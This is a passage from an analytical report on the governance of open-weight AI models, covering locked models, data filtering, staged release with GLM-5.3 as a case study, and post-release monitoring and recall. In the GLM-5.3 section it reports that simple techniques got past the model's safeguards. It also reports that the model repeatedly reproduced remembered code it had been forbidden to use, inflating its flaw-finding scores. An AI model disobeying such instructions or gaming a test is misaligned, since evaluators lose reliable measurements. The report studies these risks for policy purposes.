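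*OML* (2024) describes how enclaves could support open distribution. Anyone can download the encrypted model, but only an enclave can decrypt it. For each request, the user's computer calculates a hash, a short number derived from the text, and sends it to a permission service. If the service approves, it sends back a code. The enclave checks the code, runs the model and returns the answer.

In theory, requiring the developer's permission to run a model would restore recall. A developer that found a serious flaw could stop granting permission, and every locked copy would stop working, including those on private disks. This would do less to restore the developer's ability to observe use. If its service received only hashes, the developer could refuse a particular customer but couldn't distinguish a question about vaccines from one about weapons. People without an internet connection would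 need permissions in advance, which the developer could not withdraw before they expired.

Recall would also work only while the lock holds. Anyone who extracts the decrypted weights can publish copies that run without permission. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that even the most advanced enclave systems depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them can expose the weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), physical access to the hardware can still be enough to read the weights from memory. An attacker has to enter a data centre to get that access to a hosted model. As with the Switch, the user of a locked model already owns the machine, and its chips may have permanent flaws.

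The methods researchers have demonstrated so far fall well short of recall. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of a model and keeps the keys in protected hardware. It is designed to resist certain ways of reconstructing the weights in practice, but it offers no mathematical guarantee and does not address physical attacks or leaked keys. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that a hardware enclave no longer protects a model that has left it. It proposes storing selected weights separately as a key, so that a stolen copy does not work without them.

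*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is fairly optimistic that some protection is possible on today's hardware, but notes that most enclave systems still run on general-purpose processors, while large models usually need specialised chips. No developer appears to have used such hardware protection to recall a widely used model.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways of tying weights more closely to hardware. One uses an individual chip's physical fingerprint so that the weights give correct results only on that chip. The other builds the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. Users could not fine-tune such weights, but the developer could not correct them either, as Apple cannot correct a faulty Boot ROM. To withdraw the model, the developer would have to collect the chips.

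A locked model probably would not count as open. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. People could download a locked model, but they could run it only on suitable hardware while permission lasted, and they could not inspect or freely modify it. Tse and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum, so a locked model could count as partly open under their view.

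However, locking the model would remove many of the benefits of openness. Users would again depend on a supplier that could switch the model off, and researchers could not study the weights. In practice, a locked model would be closer to a hosted model than an open one, except that it would run on the customer's own computer.

### The UK institute's ratings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates the available techniques, based on what the institute's safeguards team calls best guesses. It appeared after *Deep Ignorance* and covers the more established methods.

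| Technique | The institute's judgement |
|---|---|
| Filtering and other curation of training data | One of the two most important techniques; can resist hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than later defences, but is hard to do accurately on web-scale data |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Dozens of training examples can undo current methods in minutes; a major area for future research |
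| Filters and monitors supplied with the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users |
| Audits with full access to the model | The other most important technique; they measure the risk and so inform the release decision |

The institute helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so it was partly judging its own work when it ranked filtering so highly. Maiwald and colleagues still describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far, but they reversed it in their own experiments for less than $80, so there is less reason for the optimism behind the institute's ranking.

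### The useful knowledge that goes with it

Dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge, so critics of filtering worry that it will make models less useful. For example, virology that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines. *Deep Ignorance* is only partly reassuring, because it acknowledges that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't catch.

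Glarou and Jaggi found some of this collateral damage. Filtering out medical documents increased the model's error in biology by about a third as much as in medicine. With gradient ascent during training, the increase in biology was about a seventh of the increase in medicine, so a more durable safeguard can also be more selective.

Filters usually remove whole documents, which often discards harmless text along with a few unwanted sentences. Rathi and Radford's technique hides only the unwanted words, so the model can still learn from the rest. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, however, the ratio of biology knowledge lost to medical knowledge lost was about the same with this technique as with removing whole documents.

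The overlap is harder to avoid in cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills as closely related as attacking and defending a computer system. Moonshot wanted to keep Kimi's general programming ability, and judging by its figures, a model that understands code well can probably find many security flaws without having read about hacking.

A reader of O'Brien's work raised the same concern about science in general. A capable enough model might reconstruct missing knowledge from basic physics and chemistry, and a developer could prevent this only by weakening the model's reasoning. O'Brien also expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". The protein models are some evidence against this, since they learned little about virus families missing from their training data. But they are small and specialised,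 and they don't reason through problems as a large language model can.

Filtering therefore makes most sense for specialised facts that few honest users need. For those who do need them, perhaps vaccine researchers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing material. The filtered model can still use this material when it is included in the prompt. An open-weight developer can't rely on this as much, because anyone who obtains the material can supply it to their own copy of the model.

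Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release is like draining a dead satellite's fuel and batteries so that it cannot explode later. Both remove the source of the danger while someone still has control. But satellite operators do this after the mission, when they no longer need the energy. A developer has to filter before anyone uses the model, so honest users must do without the missing knowledge unless they add it themselves. The knowledge is also more likely to be restored than the satellite's fuel, because anyone with the weights, the right text and a modest computing budget can try to teach the model what its developer left out.

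## What can staged release achieve when its last step cannot be undone?

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and decides before each one whether to continue. It has to filter training data or remove a module before anyone outside the company has the weights. Until then, it can let people try the model under conditions it controls. Because the developer cannot undo the last step, the earlier stages help only if they reveal problems in time or give other people a chance to prepare.

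### What each stage can reveal

A developer could take a model through six stages, though few developers use them all.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Accidents and unwanted behaviour during long, real tasks | Deliberate misuse by outsiders | Yes |
| Vetted testers | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Uses the testers did not think of | Yes |
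| Hosted access | Rare faults, common kinds of misuse, unexpected uses | Harm that requires changed weights | Yes, apart from answers already given |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How further training changes the model | Changes the service does not allow, such as editing the weights directly | Yes |
| Approved downloads | What skilled people can do with the whole file | Misuse by people who would not get approval | Not if a copy leaks |
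| Public weights | Everything else, though the developer may never see it | | No |

Wider access reveals rarer faults. If a fault appears once in 10 million requests, testers who send 100,000 requests have about a 1% chance of seeing it. A public service that handles a million requests a day has about a 75% chance of producing it within two weeks (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^14,000,000), although the provider still has to notice the fault.

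More requests to a hosted model do not reveal harm that requires changing its weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attached this warning to its own tests of how well GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts. Criminals also have good reason to avoid misusing a model while its provider is watching and to wait until they can download the weights. A month of hosted access without incident is therefore weak evidence about what will happen after the weights are public.

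Hosted fine-tuning closes some of this gap. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, which lets customers use their own data and training procedure while the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can monitor what customers do and end their access. It argues that this keeps most of the benefits of openness with less risk than publishing the weights. The claim is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in making it.

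A developer can learn still more by inviting outside researchers to alter the weights on machines it controls. Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted safety researchers direct access to a model's internals and compares this to crash-testing cars. The researchers can try nearly everything a downloader could, without needing their own copy of the weights.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model with 1.5 billion in November.

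OpenAI worked with outside researchers between these steps. A group at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news articles written by GPT-2. The largest version scored 6.9 out of 10 and the next largest 6.7, so releasing the largest seemed to add little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

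These stages differed from hosted access because OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model at each step and could not take them back. Outsiders could therefore fine-tune the smaller versions, which exposed harms that hosted access would not have revealed, while OpenAI withheld the strongest version. The method works only if the large model resembles the small ones, because studying the small ones will not reveal a dangerous ability that first appears in the largest.

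OpenAI also could not control how long it had before others built a similar model. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In February, OpenAI did not yet know what it would learn by November, though GPT-2 seems harmless by today's standards and many people now treat the company's caution as a joke. We can't tell from the lack of visible misuse whether nine months of warning helped.

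On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked about a week later, and by mid-March hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies, but it could not get the model back. In July it released a successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it.

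LLaMA's weights leaked to the public, although Meta had not planned a public release as a later stage. Transformer has suggested that developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users. The LLaMA leak is a reason to let even verified users download a model only if the developer could accept its full publication.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. *GLM-5.3*, the company's Hugging Face page for the model, says its cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected" as training continued. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a select group of partners would get the model first and that Z.AI would publish it in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on its safeguards. They also interviewed Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who is not independent of Z.AI because the two organizations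 work together. Wagner told them that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights before.

According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened hosted access more widely and finally published the weights. The hosted stage must have been short. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed paid subscriptions and an API before the weights were released, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the weights' appearance on Hugging Face to August 28.

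In early testing, defenders used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms among the partners. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) classes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, whereas Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. All these counts come from Z.AI.

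Z.AI also knew before publication that GLM-5.3 was much better at attacks than GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, scored 78.0%. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the whole gain came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a group with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training on them. A hosted trial of GLM-5.2 would not have revealed how much better at attacks such training could make it.

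Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI added three protections to GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the third is part of the weights, and Axios notes that Z.AI acknowledged it would lose control over how people modified or used the model. Under the licence, companies with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. This condition may restrain a large cloud company, but a criminal group would not seek a review.

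By September 6, nine days after publication, *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads, 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. Outside assessments came later, including CAISI's on September 17. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

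*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 29, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The model also produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and favours restricted access, but its results fit those of Irregular, an AI security company that tested the published weights in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

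Irregular also found that, in tests where researchers had inserted flaws into open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the correct version can spot what has changed, so its score may overstate how well it finds flaws in software it has never seen. Irregular forbade the model to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so anyway.

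Simple techniques can get past the safeguards without access to the weights, so testers could have found this weakness during the two weeks. Either they missed it or Z.AI knew of it and went ahead. The weakness matters less than the model's ability to build attacks, because anyone who downloaded the model could have removed the refusals anyway. The early stages revealed that ability, and Z.AI used the delay to test and prepare before publishing.

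### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice, using the example of whether to build on wild land whose value nobody yet knew. The owner can put off building but cannot restore the land afterwards. If better information will arrive in the meantime, leaving the land undeveloped has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits omits, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

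The extra value of a staged release comes from learning something that could change the decision to take the last step. A developer that holds a finished model for six months without testing it learns only what other people happen to discover.

The same reasoning gives a simple test for adding a stage. Let p be the chance that publishing the weights would cause serious harm, L the loss if it did, and V the benefit of release. Publishing at once is worth V − pL on average. Now suppose the developer adds a stage that costs c in delay. If the model is dangerous, the stage has a chance d of revealing it, and the developer then cancels the release. The average value becomes

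(1 − pd)V − p(1 − d)L − c

Subtracting the value of publishing at once leaves pd(L − V) − c, so the stage pays if

pd(L − V) > c

For example, let p = 0.02, L = 1,000, V = 100 and c = 5, in whatever unit the developer uses to compare them. If the stage has an even chance of revealing the danger (d = 0.5), it gains 0.02 × 0.5 × 900 = 9, which is more than c. If d is only 0.2, the gain is 3.6 and the delay is not worth it. The stage breaks even when d is about 0.28.

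Hosted stages may fall below that point because they reveal little about how the model behaves once its weights are changed. Suppose half the danger comes from prompting the model and half from altering its weights. If hosted access has a 50% chance of revealing the prompting danger and a 5% chance of revealing the danger from altered weights, the overall d is 0.275 and the gain is 4.95, just short of the cost. Adding a stage in which testers also alter the weights could raise the second chance to 50%, which would bring the gain back to 9.

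Each repeat of a stage gains less than the one before. If a stage with d = 0.5 finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 2% to about 1% (0.01/0.99). A second stage with the same d and the same delay would gain about 4.5, less than the 5 lost to the delay. The developer would do better to look for different faults than to run the same kind of test for longer.

A stage can also justify a release that would otherwise be a bad idea. At p = 0.15, publishing immediately would be worth 100 − 150 = −50. With the stage at d = 0.5, the average value is 92.5 − 75 − 5 = 12.5, so the developer has a reason to keep testing instead of giving up on openness.

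Nobody knows p or L well, and the formula leaves out false alarms, which would make a developer cancel a harmless release. It also assumes that the developer acts on what it learns. If the developer would release the model regardless of what the stage revealed, d is effectively zero.

The developer and the public may also get different answers from the same formula. The developer loses customers and publicity by delaying, while much of the harm falls on outsiders. If the developer counts the whole benefit of 100 but expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, then L − V is zero and no stage is worth any delay to it, even at d = 0.5.

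### Objections to delay

Delaying a release keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers. When hosted models refused to analyse the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company could use GLM-5.2 because Z.AI had published it the month before. A longer staged release might have left the company without that help.

A developer can address this by giving defenders access first. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and that a comparable model without meaningful safeguards arrived five months later. Such a head start adds to the value of waiting even if the stage does not reveal a danger. In the example with d = 0.2, if defenders' preparations reduce the loss from an undetected danger by a fifth, they add 0.02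 × 0.8 × 200 = 3.2 to the gain of 3.6, and the total of 6.8 exceeds the cost.

But defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before making a flaw public. When GLM-5.3 found a flaw in a program on launch day, the program's maker had 14 days before anyone could download the model, and the owners of the affected machines then had to install the fix.

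Another worry is that a rival will publish first, so the cautious developer loses customers without protecting anyone. This happened to OpenAI with GPT-2. How serious this worry is depends on the developer's lead and the length of the delay. Suppose comparable open-weight models appear at random, one every six months on average. The chance that at least one appears is then about 7% during a two-week delay and 63% during a six-month delay.

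Z.AI had room to delay releasing GLM-5.3, because its closest open-weight competitor overall, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, more than 20 points lower. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year earlier. Well-funded attackers might therefore have found similar help elsewhere, but they could not simply download an equivalent model. A long delay makes much less sense for a developer whose model only matches what is already public.

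GLM-5.3's test results weaken one argument for doubting that the danger justifies any delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the alarm may exceed the threat, because American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not make a target run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. The Kimi K3 result was fair evidence about that model in July but little evidence about GLM-5.3, which did far better on the same test a few weeks later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 that open-weight models this skilled would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells hosted models, but that does not make the warning wrong.

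Weights shared for early access can also leak, as LLaMA's did. If a developer sends the weights to 100 approved recipients and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Hosted stages avoid most of this risk because testers never receive the weights. Testers can still pass on what they learn, and anyone who steals a tester's password can use the model until the developer notices and closes the account.

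The objection about power is harder to answer, because whoever controls the stages decides who counts as a trusted defender. The partners named for GLM-5.3 were Chinese universities and security firms, while Baptista and Chen describe Glasswing as a consortium of Western companies. Small security teams and volunteers who maintain widely used software may be unable to join either group. Z.AI used this argument against Anthropic, writing that the world "must also have an open shield".

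*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cybersecurity models. Temporary restrictions give the developer less lasting power, but they offer protection only while they are in place. Developers can make either approach fairer by publishing the rules for admission and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company. They can also share a model's results instead of giving access to it. Z.AI launched a programme in which maintainers of open-source software can have a GLM model scan it for flaws, which helps them without giving them a tool for attacking other people's software.

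### Criteria for the next step

Thinking Machines has set out the clearest general plan for staged release. At each step, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports, then uses what it learns to choose the next step. Access can go to defenders first, then to the public under monitoring, and eventually to anyone who wants the weights. The stages do not automatically end in publication. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become acceptable once defences improve.

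The company's own practice has been mixed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that Inkling's weights were available at launch, while the smaller Inkling-Small was in preview and its weights would follow after testing. Releasing Inkling's weights at launch may have been reasonable, since it had gone through the tests described earlier and neither model was at the frontier.

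More importantly, the plan lacks criteria. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify a step, how to allow for uncertainty, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether society is ready, and it intends to publish a fuller framework. One useful rule, from Tse and colleagues, is to retest the affected parts of a model whenever the form of release changes. DeepSeek's separate approval for open weights follows the same principle.

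Workable criteria would state in advance both what the developer must show and what would make it stop. They might look like this, with numbers that are only illustrations:

| Before this step | The developer must show | It stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Staff have used the model on real tasks for a month and explained every serious incident | The model evades restrictions and nobody knows why |
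| Hosted access | Testers confirm that they had enough time and access, and have retested every serious fault | Simple prompts still defeat the safeguards |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The service has handled 3 million relevant requests without giving serious help to an attacker | Monitoring misses harmful requests that staff send as a check |
| Any download of the weights | Versions altered for harm stay below the red line by the chosen margin, and software makers have had 90 days to fix reported flaws | More effort by the testers keeps raising the dangerous scores |

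The figure of 3 million requests comes from applying the rule of three to a failure rate below about one in a million on similar requests. The last row covers both approved and public downloads because a leak can quickly make a model public even if only approved users could download it.

Developers can also measure d. Staff could train 20 hidden faults into copies of the model, including some that appear only after fine-tuning, and give the copies to testers who do not know what to look for. If the testers find 6 of the 20, d is roughly 0.3 for faults like those. The estimate is rough because there are so few faults, and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. But if the testers find none of the faults that appear after fine-tuning, the stage cannot support a decision to publish the weights.

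A deadline for each decision would prevent a cautious developer from keeping control of the weights indefinitely by postponing the decision, provided that it can still decide to stop the release. Z.AI gave an approximate date for publishing the weights when it announced its safety assessment. Customers and competitors then expect the weights on that date, which makes it harder to act on a bad test result. A developer could instead promise to announce its decision and reasons by the date.

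## What can be monitored and repaired after release?

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can learn about their use only from traces that other people leave. A hosting site counts downloads, a cloud company knows who rents its machines, and a bank may work out which model its attackers used. Each trace covers only part of the use, and the people a developer worries about most can avoid leaving many of these traces.

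### Downloads and derivatives

Hosting sites give the widest view of how a model spreads after release. On Hugging Face, anyone can see how often a model is downloaded and which other models are listed as derived from it. Download counts can overstate or understate use. A system that downloads the file every time it starts inflates the count, and a company that downloads the file once and copies it to 500 servers adds only one download.

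Tracing derivatives gets harder with each round of modification. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds removed from an original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models on the site, found that model cards, the descriptions people publish with a model, get shorter over the generations and more often include a note that software wrote them. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can also leave out the parent model's name.

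Rules about acceptable use tend to disappear in the same way. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that when a derivative's licence differs from its parent's, the change is usually from restrictive to permissive. Of the top 500 open-weight models, 61.4% have permissive licences and 17.8% have custom licences with use restrictions, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, have a separate use policy.

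Some of these changes probably breach the original terms. Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counts a licence change as a conflict if the original model is under a Responsible AI Licence, which forbids certain harmful uses, and the derivative is under another kind of licence. Tse and colleagues conclude that use restrictions do not reliably carry over to uploaded derivatives. They cite a May 2026 study of the question by Xu and colleagues, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*.

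If each new upload has an 80% chance of keeping the restrictions, only about half of the derivatives would still have them after three rounds (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A criminal would ignore the restrictions anyway, but an honest company may never learn that the original developer forbade what it is doing. Hosting sites also lose a simple reason for taking a derivative down.

### Rented computers and hosted services

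The largest models are hard to run without leaving a commercial record. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so holding it in memory requires at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to seven chips. Most people who want that much hardware have to rent it, and the cloud company then knows who is paying and how many chips they use.

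A cloud company usually can't tell what a customer is doing with a model. A team looking for new medicines and a team planning an attack might rent identical machines. People can run smaller models on a laptop, which leaves no rental record.

Some companies sell hosted access to open-weight models that others developed. These hosts receive every request and can look for abuse, but the original developer benefits only if they share what they find. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes several obstacles to sharing. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers may also prevent it from sharing.

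A study for NIST draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It covers deployed AI in general, so many of the problems it describes arise even when one company controls the whole system. Experts at the workshops complained that they lacked agreed methods, had too little information from other companies, and often did not know what to measure.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can also learn from abuse of comparable hosted models. If a provider catches customers using a new trick to get help with ransomware, people are probably trying it on open-weight models too. But monitoring hosted models misses the same things as a hosted stage before release, so developers can infer little from the rate of abuse there about the rate on private machines.

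### Incident reports

Some misuse becomes visible only through the damage it does. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public accounts that the attackers used a Chinese network-probing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers hosted access, so the attackers may have used the model without downloading its weights.

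Nobody collects such reports consistently. Rao and colleagues note that no central body receives them, and that each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria. Experts at the workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also thought that current monitoring depends too much on which incidents reach the news.

Underreporting makes trends in AI-assisted attacks hard to see. Suppose investigators recognise the role of AI in one out of ten such attacks, and one in five of those cases reaches a database. Then 100 attacks a month produce about two reports. If attacks doubled, the database would receive about four, and a change from two to four in one month could easily be chance.

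### Fingerprints and watermarks

Before publishing a model, developers can try to make it identifiable. A fingerprint helps show which model a copy came from, and an output watermark helps show that a model produced a particular text or image.

A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give an odd answer to a secret phrase. If a company later offers a suspiciously similar model under another name, the developer can send it the phrase and check for the odd answer. If there are ten phrases, and an unrelated model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each expected answer by accident, the chance that it gives all ten is 1 in 10³⁰.

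Anyone with the file can also compare its weights directly with another model's. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative remains much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. A hosting site could use this to recognise renamed copies. A checksum would not identify modified copies, because changing a single weight changes the checksum.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat these techniques with some effort. Someone can train away the odd answers, or use the original model's outputs to train a new model with entirely different weights. Neither technique helps with a copy that outsiders can't question or inspect.

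One common way to watermark text uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into equal "green" and "red" halves before each word. The software then slightly favours green words, which a reader won't notice. In unmarked text of n words, about half will be green, with a standard deviation of √n/2. An unmarked passage of 200 words should therefore have about 100 green words, give or take 7. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of a count that high in unmarked text is below one in 100 million.

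With a downloaded model, the user's software chooses the words, so the user can leave the watermark out. The developer can instead train the model to prefer the green words, but fine-tuning may weaken that preference. If only 107 of 200 words are green, nobody can reliably distinguish the passage from ordinary text.

A weakened watermark can still be useful across a large amount of text. The same proportion in 20,000 words gives 10,700 green ones, which is about ten standard deviations above the average. Investigators might therefore recognise a spam campaign from hundreds of messages even if no single message is sufficient evidence. But a spammer can have another model reword the text, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that determined users can easily remove watermarks. Tse and colleagues still think watermarks help researchers study how AI-generated material spreads.

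### Replacement, removal and warnings

If one of these traces reveals a serious fault, companies other than the developer can do part of the repair. For example, if ten companies that sell hosted access handle 70% of all requests to the model, they could protect 70% of its use by installing a better version. Some faults are in the software that runs the model, and an ordinary update can fix those without changing the weights.

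Hosting sites have more influence over private copies than the developer does, at least before people make them. Tse and colleagues see these sites as a natural place for identity checks and other access controls. A site that wants to remove a model must act quickly, however. GLM-5.3 averaged roughly 45,000 downloads a day in its first nine days. Even if many were repeat downloads by automated systems, thousands of users would already have had the model if a site had removed it on the second day.

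Warnings can reach honest businesses if those businesses know which models they use. The House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the United States but hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A business that buys the product may then ignore a warning about the model because it doesn't know the product contains it.

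Press coverage described removal as slower than the committees did. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports a warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword applies that estimate to foreign technology in general, with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE as the main example, and warns that AI is following the same pattern. It says only that replacing the derivatives themselves "can take months of work".

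Both timescales could be right. One company might well need months to switch to another model. Switching across a whole economy could take longer, because many companies would first have to discover that they use the model. The committees also want American firms to switch to American models, so they have a reason to stress the drawbacks of dependence. But a company would face the same work if it had to remove an American model because of a dangerous flaw.

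### What would a legal recall mean?

A government can recall a hosted model almost at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had already been published, the same order could have stopped only further distribution.

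Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026.

The Act doesn't explain how to recall a model that has been downloaded. It defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system from reaching the market, and recall as getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. These definitions refer to finished systems, while Article 93 applies to models. The developer of an open-weight model cannot get back, take out of service or disable a copy on someone else's disk.

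The Commission might also struggle to learn that a recall was necessary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that, according to the EU's own code of practice, misuse of open models is hard to monitor after release.

National authorities in the EU have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product, so they can act against businesses that have built on a faulty model. It is harder to act against the person who removed the model's safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original model, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

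A legal recall of published weights would therefore have to combine orders to several groups:

| Who receives the order | What they could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stop distribution, offer a replacement and warn users | Every existing copy |
| Hosting sites | Remove the model and any derivatives they can recognise | Private copies and sites in other countries |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to run the model | Copies on private machines, and customers who conceal what they run |
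| Businesses | Replace the model in their products | Products whose makers don't know they contain it |
| Private owners | Delete their copies | The copies of anyone who ignores the order |

### Bans and export controls

The United States has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of advanced models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for including them and banning any that fail. Critics reply that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because copies of the weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on computers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A banned model would survive on the dark web, but ordinary companies would not look for it there.

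This argument is persuasive for ordinary users and for the largest models, which few people can run at home. The ban would also inconvenience less skilled criminals, who rely on others to publish modified versions where they are easy to find. The argument is weaker for small models, because one downloaded copy can run on a laptop indefinitely. A foreign government with its own data centres would hardly be affected. MacCarthy accepts that the ban could not easily reach offshore companies and proposes working with China on specific shared dangers, such as biological weapons.

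A ban would also need a review that tests models without their safeguards, ideally before publication, when a ban can still keep the weights private.

The committees' narrower recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and one group of proposals has the heading "Know What Is Running". A government can enforce such rules by auditing its suppliers, but the rules would do nothing about criminals. Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

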